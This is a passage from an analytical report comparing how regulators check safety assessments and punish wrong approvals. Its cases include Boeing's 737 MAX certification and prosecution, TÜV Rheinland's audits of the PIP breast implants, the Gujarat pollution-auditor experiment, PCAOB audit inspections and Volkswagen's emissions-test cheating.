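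The production cap has risen over the same period from 38 a month to 42, and then to 47 by the summer of 2026, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026). When the FAA renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years in 2022, it wrote that it expected to verify Boeing's improvements before extending the authority again. In 2025 it renewed the authority for another three years, until 2028. The second short renewal suggests that the FAA was not yet satisfied.

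The FAA has kept tighter control over new designs. When it certified the MAX-7, a shorter version of the aircraft, on 3 August 2026, it said that it had "performed or directly reviewed significant work" on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts (FAA (2026)). Those areas include MCAS. The review took almost a decade, compared with about five years for the first MAX. Some of the extra time went on design changes, including a new anti-icing system for the engines, so the difference does not show how much time closer FAA involvement added.

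### How Europe does it

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves a manufacturer's design organisation as a whole. The company must have verification engineers, independent of the designers, who check each document that shows compliance with a rule. The company then declares compliance in its own name and no employee signs for the government, so in this respect the European system is closer to self-assessment than to the American system. Approved companies can also authorise minor design changes without asking EASA.

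EASA issues the type certificate itself and decides which parts of the evidence its experts will examine. EU rules tell it to consider how novel, complex and critical a feature is, along with the company's past performance. The FAA considers much the same factors, and both agencies depend on the manufacturer to describe the feature accurately. Under EASA's system, no engineer has to serve both the manufacturer and the regulator, but this also means that no one inside the company has a duty to act for the regulator.

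EASA, the European regulator, did not catch the problems with MCAS either. It accepted the MAX in 2017 largely based on the FAA's work, as the two agencies' agreement to recognise each other's certificates allows. After the crashes, it stopped relying on the FAA and reviewed the aircraft's flight controls as a whole, not just MCAS. Its own pilots flew the modified MAX in September 2020.

EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA. It agreed that Boeing had repaired MCAS, but it was more worried about how a false sensor reading would affect the crew. It allowed pilots to switch off the stall warning that shakes the control column when they knew the warning was false, temporarily banned one type of high-precision landing approach, and got Boeing to commit to making the aircraft more resilient to sensor failures.

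EASA's review is good evidence that a regulator can examine another country's aircraft in depth. It is weaker evidence for the European system of certification, because EASA started after two crashes, with a known cause, and had nearly two years to do the work. The FAA's engineers did not have that warning or that much time in 2016. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members included Europeans, took no position on whether the American system of company units was a good idea. It asked whether the FAA could make the system less bureaucratic so that engineers on both sides could talk to each other more easily.

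## Outside assessors chosen and paid by the company

In both American and European aviation, most of the people who check an aircraft work for its manufacturer. Other laws require a company to use a separate firm, such as an accounting firm to audit its books or a notified body to assess its medical devices. The company usually chooses and pays this outside assessor.

An outside assessor's staff work for a different employer, which removes much of the pressure that Boeing's unit members described. A manager with a late project cannot reduce the assessors' pay rises or move them down a furlough list. The assessors also see the work of many manufacturers, so they can compare one product with others. But they know each product less well than the people who built it, and on a short visit they mostly see what the company shows them.

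With outside assessors, the commercial pressure moves from the employee to the assessment firm. A company that dislikes a report can hire a different assessor the next year. Losing one client out of hundreds may not hurt an assessor much, but a reputation for strictness could drive away many more, and a reputation for leniency could attract new ones.

### The implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

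Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was a French maker of silicone breast implants. Under a 1993 EU directive, it needed approval from a notified body to sell them, and it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later.

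TÜV checked whether PIP followed its approved procedures for ordering, receiving, testing and storing raw materials. Its auditors told PIP when they were coming and reviewed documents, but did not test the implants. In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says this was because the rules required it to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not the final products.

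From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with an unauthorised gel instead of the approved one from the American supplier NuSil. Employees hid the unauthorised gel when they heard that an audit was coming, and PIP deleted purchases of it from its database. But PIP never falsified its records of the approved gel. Those records showed that it bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and in later audits up to February 2009. They told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

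Doctors raised the alarm after noticing that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, The Republic reported. Inspectors from the French health products agency visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received its implants, according to FDAnews. The French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution, because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. He died in 2019, according to Euronews (2021).

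### Whether TÜV was liable

Courts in different countries reached opposite conclusions under the same directive. In 2013 a German court found that TÜV had not breached its duty of care, and an appeal court agreed, according to CMS's *PIP-case* (2017). Germany's highest civil court then asked the EU Court of Justice what the directive required. The EU court ruled in February 2017 that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps if there is evidence that a device may not comply. According to a company press release on EuropaWire (2023), German courts later rejected every claim, the last in September 2023, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also found for TÜV.

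French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay 1,700 women about $3,300 each. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that ruling in 2015, and France's highest civil court then quashed the reversal. In February 2021, the Aix court held TÜV liable in a second set of cases. According to the court's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), it accepted claims from 13,456 women and refused 6,205 others, whose documents did not show that they had the model TÜV had certified. It awarded each successful claimant a provisional €3,000 for anxiety, about €40 million in total. In May 2021, the Paris appeal court also found TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

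In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the Aix court's finding of fault but quashed the award. The Aix judges had contradicted themselves by holding TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001 onwards, although PIP began the fraud in late 2002 and the clue that TÜV missed dated from 2004. The case went to the Lyon appeal court to settle the damages. Some women had already won final sums elsewhere. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes an award to 13 of them averaging €16,555. In two rulings in 2024 the Cour de cassation again held that a certifier could be liable for failing to make surprise visits, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

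The dispute was over what counts as evidence that a device may not comply. TÜV argued that nothing had given it reason to examine PIP's purchases. It said that PIP's rupture rate from 2002 to 2007 was about 0.04 percent, in line with other makers, and rose only at the end of 2009. It added that matching gel to implants would have been complicated, since PIP bought many materials, made several products and kept stocks. The French judges replied that the missing purchases were the evidence, and that they were missing from records the auditors said they had looked at. The judges seem right. Complexity would be a good excuse for missing a 10 percent shortfall, but PIP had bought none of its main ingredient in a year when its output roughly tripled. TÜV could have confirmed this by telephoning NuSil.

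TÜV also argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it, and the criminal courts found that TÜV was a victim of the fraud. But CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, written after an early ruling, pointed out that a notified body can't necessarily rely on a client's fraud as a defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

The rulings against TÜV were based on carelessness. The Cour de cassation did not find that TÜV had favoured a client because the client was paying, so the case is fairly weak evidence about conflicts of interest. Payment may still have mattered indirectly. The directive allowed surprise visits but did not require them, and a notified body that chose to make them would have inconvenienced its clients in a way that its competitors did not.

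### What the EU changed in 2017

*EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the EU's revision of its medical device rules. The new regulation, adopted in 2017, requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years and to test samples there. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so the company would have faced at least one such visit. For devices in the highest risk class, notified bodies must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of material a company buys matches the number of devices it makes.

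The regulation also made it harder to become a notified body. Under the old rules, each member state largely decided for itself which firms qualified. Now experts from the European Commission and other member states join the assessment. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body, but it may not apply to two at once for the same product, which makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one.

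The tougher standard for assessors caused delays. Every existing notified body had to qualify again, and only some had done so when the rules took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned. Manufacturers had to queue for new certificates, even for devices that hospitals had used for years. In March 2023 the EU postponed the deadline for replacing old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the rest, because hospitals might otherwise have run short of devices. As a result, some devices could stay on sale under the old approvals for a decade after the EU had decided that those approvals were too weak.

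### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The PIP case can't show how much the choice of assessor matters, because nobody knows what a different assessor would have done. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this question with an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years running, and could lose their licence for a false report. The regulator still thought the reports too unreliable to use. Some auditors charged less than it cost to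 take the measurements, which suggests that they weren't taking all of them.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
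| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Typical fee per audit | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Repeat checks | None that auditors expected | A random 20 percent of readings, without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Staff from engineering colleges did the repeat checks, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants in the same places as the auditor. Near the end of the second year they also checked some of the plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution levels in both groups.

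Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a kind of smoke pollution. The repeat checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that were low enough to pass but not suspiciously low. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings.

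The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Auditors still misreported some results, placing 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat checks.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed the plants in both groups and found that average pollution at those under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

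### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, they could attribute the improvement to the new rules as a whole. They could also rule out that the new scheme had attracted more honest auditors, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the difference came from their incentives.

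Every plant in the scheme got all of the new rules, so the study's design cannot separate their effects. The accuracy bonus began a year after the other rules, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that it improved reporting further. That evidence is weaker because the auditors had also had a year to get used to repeat checks.

The researchers argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business, and the risk of an occasional repeat check may not outweigh that. Without repeat checks, a plant can bribe an auditor it didn't choose. And random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking samples. The argument is plausible but theoretical, and the experiment doesn't show which change a government should pick if it can afford only one.

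Higher pay alone is the least likely explanation. The researchers estimate that auditors earned about 21,000 rupees more per plant under the new rules, but that doing the job properly cost them about 26,000 rupees more. An auditor interested only in money could have taken the extra pay and kept inventing numbers, unless the repeat checks made that risky.

The results may not apply everywhere. The plants were small or medium-sized, the scheme ran for only two years, and around 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. The regulator was also unusually willing to act. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the electricity or water of about one in ten of the plants. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect where plants didn't expect the regulator to act on them.

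### How the United States reformed company audits

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in late 2001 after years of misleading accounts, which its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Demetrios Logothetis, who now chairs the US audit regulator, blames the way Andersen ran itself. According to Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*, Andersen's technical specialists told the partner in charge what the accounting should be, but he was free to ignore them.

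Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Executives had often chosen the firm that would audit their own figures, and the act gave that choice to the board's audit committee, whose members must be independent of management. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and resolves its disputes with executives. The act bars auditors from selling their audit clients certain other services, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems, because a firm with a large consulting contract has more to lose by upsetting the client.

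Congress also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that inspects audit firms and can fine them. It works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The board inspects a firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years otherwise. It must publish a report on each inspection.

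The company still pays the auditor and can keep the same one indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of forcing companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Ernst & Young has audited Coca-Cola for about a century. The United States changed who within the company hires the auditor and added a form of repeat check, but unlike Gujarat, it did not assign auditors at random or pay them from a central pool.

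### What the audit board's inspections have found

The audit board's inspectors read an audit team's working papers and interview its members. They record a serious deficiency when they believe the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. The audited company's accounts may still be correct. The figures below come from PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) and, for the earlier years, from Thomson Reuters (2025). The "Big Four" (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PwC) together audit about 80 percent of the US stock market by value.

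| Year of inspection | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 12% |
| 2021 | 34% | 16% |
| 2022 | 40% | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |

These rates cover only the audits the board inspected, many of which it picked because they looked risky, and that pushes the rates up. But Logothetis, who spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, said that firms work out which clients the board is likely to choose and "send an army of people" to review those files, which pushes the rates down. This preparation is a milder version of what PIP's employees did when they hid the gel before an audit. The board selects some audits at random partly to counter it.

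In 2025 the Big Four's rate fell to 8 percent, or 20 of 256 audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 28 percent to under 5 percent, which the firm credits to its $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) questions the Big Four's improvement. It puts the odds that chance explains the improvement at 1 in 14,000, and estimates that the recent trend would have brought the rate down to between 14 and 17 percent. The board published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement, but none for this one. The board also dated the four reports up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier it dated them all on the same day. The post suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed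 some of the inspectors' findings at the firms' request, but acknowledges that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The statistics rule out chance, but they don't support one explanation over the other. The post starts its trend in 2022, when the rates were at their worst after the pandemic. The Big Four's rate was 12 percent in 2020, so a return to near that level would not be very surprising. The suspicion is still hard to dismiss because the regulator was changing at the same time.

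In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 percent to $362.1 million and the chair's salary by 52 percent, according to CFO Brew (2026). The SEC has also advertised jobs in a new group, which led to suspicions that it plans to take over some of the board's work (CFO Brew, *PCAOB chair addresses the board's credibility problem*). Umesh (2026) reported in November that the board will nonetheless enter 2027 with a five-year strategy and a budget of $350 million (*PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

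Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control rather than on individual audits, and he cites the FAA as his model. He said the FAA examines an airline's records and internal processes instead of picking 30 or 55 aircraft from its fleet to check. He also said he did not want to look at fewer audits and might look at more.

There is a good case for this, since one bad rule inside a firm can spoil hundreds of audits, as he thinks happened at Andersen. But the FAA is an odd model to choose without reservation, given how badly its reliance on Boeing's systems turned out. TÜV also examined a system, and PIP's procedures were in order. The fault was in the implants, and finding it required opening one. In June 2026 the board also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's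 *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. If both plans go ahead, the board will depend more on the firms' own controls while fewer outsiders test them.

### Conditions that made assessors more accurate

The best-supported condition is that someone other than the assessor rechecks the same thing without warning, and that the assessor faces consequences if the results differ. Gujarat's auditors had faced licensing rules and a limit on repeat business for more than a decade, but their reports were still poor. The reports became much more accurate when a fifth of the auditors' readings were subject to a second measurement, although other changes were made at the same time. TÜV faced no similar check until French inspectors visited PIP's factory.

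The second checker also needs to be independent. The colleges that repeated the measurements in Gujarat never audited plants of that kind, so they weren't competing for the same clients. The audit board's inspectors don't work for the audit firms, but the board answers to the SEC, which has just replaced the board's leadership. Outsiders can no longer be sure what a fall in the deficiency rate means.

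Taking the choice and the payment away from the company probably also helps, but the evidence is thinner. Companies paid the Big Four throughout, yet the firms' deficiency rate rose from 12 percent to 26 percent and then fell to 8 percent, so other factors clearly matter a great deal. Resources may be one of them. In 2024 inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 61 percent of the audits they examined at small firms outside the big networks, American and foreign together. That was three times the Big Four's rate, although clients pay both kinds of firm. In Gujarat the fee was too low for honest work, and a company that only wants a certificate has little reason to pay for more.

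All of this is easier when a second person can repeat the measurement. A technician can retest a chimney ten days later, and a laboratory can identify a gel. An aircraft's safety analysis consists largely of judgements, so a second assessor may share the first one's assumptions. But some of those judgements rest on facts that an outsider could check. For example, an outsider could have used a simulator and a few dozen airline pilots to test Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond to an MCAS failure within four seconds.

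## Penalties and liability after a wrong approval

Checking every assessment a second time is expensive, so governments often check a few and punish companies whose assessments prove false. Recent AI laws rely partly on the same threat. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual reasoning in 1968. A company has no financial reason to cut a corner as long as

chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from cutting the corner

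A company can be punished only if someone notices the failure and investigators trace it to the company. If half of failures are noticed and half of those are traced, the chance of punishment is one in four, so the penalty must be more than four times the gain to deter the company. The chance is lower still when harm appears decades later or looks like a user's mistake. The penalty also can't exceed what the company can pay. PIP went into liquidation, so the women with its implants sued TÜV.

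The formula assumes that the company knows it is cutting a corner. The threat of a bigger fine for causing a crash works best on people who already have doubts. Most of Boeing's engineers believed that pilots could easily handle an MCAS failure, so the threat would probably have seemed irrelevant to them.

Airline crashes are among the easiest failures to notice and trace, and within weeks of the Lion Air crash the FAA and the airlines knew that MCAS was involved. The prosecution of Boeing is therefore mostly a test of whether the punishment is severe enough.

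### The 2021 settlement

On 7 January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to suspend the case for three years, then drop it if Boeing kept its promises. In the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group about MCAS. That group decides how much training pilots need when they move to a new version of an aircraft.

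The charge therefore covered pilot training but not the certification of the design. Prosecutors counted it in Boeing's favour that other employees had told FAA airworthiness staff about the wider scope of MCAS. This fits the inspector general's finding that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change.

The department announced a total of $2.5 billion, but most of that was compensation to airlines for the grounding, and Boeing could subtract what it had already paid them. The fine was less than a tenth of the total. The table also lists the terms of the 2025 agreement that replaced this one.

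| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | Another $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing |
| Spending on compliance and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Who watches Boeing's compliance | Boeing reports to prosecutors | A consultant hired by Boeing, who also reports to prosecutors |

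Prosecutors based the fine on Boeing's estimated gain of $243.6 million, which was Boeing's own figure for what simulator training for MAX pilots would have cost. Federal sentencing guidelines allowed a fine of one to two times that gain, and prosecutors chose the minimum. By Becker's formula, a fine equal to the gain deters only a company that is certain to be caught. The maximum, twice the gain, would deter only a company that thought its chance of punishment was above 50 percent.

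The prosecutors' fine was a small part of what the crashes cost Boeing. In January 2020 the company estimated that the regulators' grounding of the aircraft would cost more than $18 billion, over 70 times the fine.

The Justice Department decided against an independent monitor to check that Boeing was keeping its promises. It reasoned that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. This is hard to reconcile with the House staff's evidence that Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to play down MCAS, years before the events the prosecutors described.

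### The trial of Mark Forkner

In October 2021, a grand jury indicted Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA in March 2016 to take MCAS out of the flight crew manual. According to the Justice Department's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*, he discovered the change to MCAS in November 2016. His alleged crime was deliberately keeping it from the training group, which then deleted every reference to MCAS from its final report. By this account, he did not know about the redesign when he made his request in March, which partly answers the House staff's open question of whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request.

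The jury acquitted Mark Forkner of wire fraud on 23 March 2022, after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the changes and that Boeing and the FAA had made him a scapegoat, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Prosecutors had relied on his internal messages, including one in which he said he had "unknowingly" misled regulators, a word that probably weakened their case. One juror called the affair a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", FLYING reported.

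Forkner was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges. Boeing had admitted that he and a colleague deceived the FAA, but a jury acquitted him. These outcomes are legally compatible, because a company's admission does not prove an employee's guilt. But Boeing benefited from an account in which two pilots misled one FAA office, because it kept senior managers out of the case and helped the company avoid an independent monitor.

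### The breach and the rejected plea

The door plug blew out of the Alaska Airlines aircraft on 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's three-year deferred prosecution agreement was due to end.

In May 2024 the Justice Department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. The department's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. In its own risk assessments between 2021 and 2023, Boeing had identified a risk that out-of-sequence work, meaning jobs done later than the assembly plan intends, could lead it to deliver unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives prioritised moving aircraft through the factory over reducing such work, and the compliance office took no part in the assessments.

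The department also found that Boeing had too few safeguards against giving the FAA false statements about finished aircraft. This mattered even while the FAA was signing the certificate for every MAX, because a Boeing employee first had to certify, relying on the factory's records, that the aircraft matched its approved design. The process therefore still included some self-assessment.

Two months later Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor, who had also presided over Forkner's trial, rejected the deal on 5 December 2024. One of the two reasons in his order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *United States of America v. The Boeing Company*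 (2024), was a clause requiring the government to choose the monitor in keeping with its commitment to diversity, which he thought would bring race into the choice.

The other concerned the monitor's power. The government would pick six candidates, Boeing could strike one, and the monitor would report to the government. Boeing's probation would require it to hire the monitor but could not require it to follow the monitor's advice on fraud. O'Connor wanted the court to have a role because, after prosecutors had supervised Boeing for three years, "the Government's attempt to ensure compliance has failed".

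The judge had a point, since a monitor has little power if the company can ignore it. But rejecting the plea deal led to a weaker result. In May 2025, with a trial approaching, the Justice Department signed an agreement not to prosecute. Boeing admitted the facts again and agreed to the payments in the table, but it avoided a conviction and could choose its own compliance consultant, as Fortune (2025) reported.

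### The dismissal and the appeal

The department then asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, arguing among other things that it might lose at trial. He called that argument "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the crime. He was probably right. Forkner's acquittal shows that a jury could doubt the department's account, but Boeing had promised in 2021 not to dispute the facts in its confession if the case resumed.

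Judge O'Connor dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, although he agreed with the families that the deal did not secure "the necessary accountability", according to the long quotations in *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a Volokh Conspiracy post by the families' lawyer. He held that a judge can't refuse a dismissal just because he disagrees with the government about the public interest, and he found no bad faith.

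The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them on 31 March 2026. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) held that their objections to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended it. It also held that prosecutors had consulted them adequately in a video call before the 2025 agreement. The court said it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the dismissal served the public.

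The families' lawyer objected that the Fifth Circuit had turned them away in 2023 for coming too early and was now telling them they had come too late (The Volokh Conspiracy, *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, 2026). The court later refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The Justice Department can still revive the charge if it decides, before the agreement expires in 2027 or later, that Boeing has broken it.

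Payments from the second fund for victims' families began in September 2026. The two funds total $944.5 million, or about $2.7 million for each person who died (Ryan 2026, *Boeing 737 MAX Victim-Fund Payments Set To Begin*). Families can also sue. In 2021, Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, so the juries in those cases decide only how much it owes, and a third such trial was due after August 2026 (Law360, *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*).

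### Who paid for the approval itself

No one did, if the approval means the finding that MCAS met the safety rules. Every penalty was for something else.

| Who | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | $487.2 million in criminal fines | Deceiving the FAA group that sets pilot training |
| Boeing | $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Misleading the public after the crashes |
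| Dennis Muilenburg, former chief executive | $1 million to the same agency | The same statements |
| Boeing | $6.6 million to the FAA in 2021 | Missing targets in its 2015 settlement, and other cases including pressure on unit members |
| Mark Forkner | None | Acquitted |

According to the SEC (2022), Boeing and Muilenburg knew after the first crash that MCAS was a continuing safety problem but reassured the public. Prosecutors charged none of the unit members, managers or FAA officials who helped approve the software.

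Investigators found that Boeing had largely met the rules as written, and it is much easier to prosecute a lie than a poor judgement. There is a decent argument for not prosecuting poor judgement, since an engineer who could go to prison for an honest mistake might refuse to sign anything unusual or stop writing doubts down. But a company with a badly reasoned safety assessment then faces little legal risk as long as it tells the regulator what it did. The obvious thing to penalise is withholding evidence, such as Boeing's ten-second test result, because a court can establish whether a company had a document and whether it sent it.

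The FAA's own fines have been too small to matter much. In 2021, after further investigation, it dropped a claim that Boeing had retaliated against a unit manager who reported undue pressure. The FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022) therefore reduced the penalty by $33,333. Also in 2021, the agency expected a new law to allow much larger fines for pressuring unit members (FAA (2021)).

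In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of $3.1 million, which it said was the most the law allowed, for violations around the time of the door plug accident. One allegation was that a Boeing employee pressed a unit member to sign off a MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had found that it did not comply (FAA (2025)). The proposed fine was about a quarter of the profit that Moody's once estimated Boeing made on a single MAX. Losing the authority to sign for finished aircraft, which the FAA withdrew from 2019, was a more serious threat to Boeing because it could delay every delivery.

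### Why carmakers can certify themselves

Under a 1966 law, American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some of the cars after they go on sale. If a car fails a standard, or has a dangerous defect that no standard covers, the agency can order a recall, and the maker has to repair the cars for free. Fines can reach about $140 million for a related series of violations, and a large recall can cost far more. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, which suggests the threat works reasonably well for faults they know about.

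Self-certification works for cars because many of the safety standards set numerical limits. In the main frontal test, a car hits a rigid barrier at up to 35 miles per hour with belted dummies inside. A head-injury score calculated from the dummy's sensors may not exceed 700, and the chest of the average-sized male dummy may not compress by more than 63 millimetres. Any competent laboratory can buy the car, repeat the crash and get roughly the same result without seeing the manufacturer's reasoning or internal documents.

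An FAA engineer who doubted Boeing's safety assessment for MCAS would have had to know which sensors the software used and then dispute how quickly pilots react, with no number in the regulations to settle the matter.

Carmakers' self-certification is weaker where no standard applies. General Motors fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some of its engineers knew about the stalling for around a decade before the company began recalling about 2.6 million cars in 2014. The crashes had looked like driver error, so for years nobody outside the company traced them to the switch. A compensation fund attributed 124 deaths to the switch. NHTSA fined General Motors $35 million, then the legal maximum, and the company paid $900 million to settle a criminal case in 2015.

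Software raises the same difficulty. NHTSA had no performance standard for driver-assistance systems when it began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021. The agency took more than two years to get a recall, which covered about two million cars. Four months later, it opened another inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

A numerical standard can still fail if the manufacturer knows exactly how the government will measure it. Carmakers measure exhaust fumes in a standard laboratory test, running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and send the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency certifies the car before it goes on sale and repeats the test on a sample of models.

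Volkswagen could not get its new diesel engines to meet the American limit on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, without compromising on things like fuel economy and convenience. From the 2009 model year, it sold them with software that detected emissions tests from the speed, the air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers. The car ran its pollution controls fully during a test but turned them down on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

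The EPA could not catch this by retesting the cars, because it ran the same tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that hoped to show that American diesels were cleaner than European ones, made the discovery. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable instruments in the boots of three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens exceeded the emissions limit many times over, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it.

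The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's air regulator retested them and found that they still exceeded emissions limits. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels until it explained the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted that it had installed software to cheat on emissions tests. The cheating software was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

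Volkswagen has put the total cost of its emissions scandal at more than €30 billion. It pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, more than five times Boeing's. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for seven years. In May 2025 a German court convicted four former managers and gave two of them prison terms.

In theory this is a strong deterrent, but it came after more than six years of undetected sales and depended on researchers who weren't looking for fraud. It also failed to deter the engine maker Cummins, which agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion over illegal emissions software in pickup trucks, some of them built after the Volkswagen scandal broke. The size of the fine apparently matters less when a company thinks that no test will find the software. Within days of announcing the Volkswagen case, the EPA sensibly told carmakers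 that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, without telling them what those tests would be.

### How the nuclear industry polices itself

Some industries punish their own members before an accident happens. The best-known example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States is a member.

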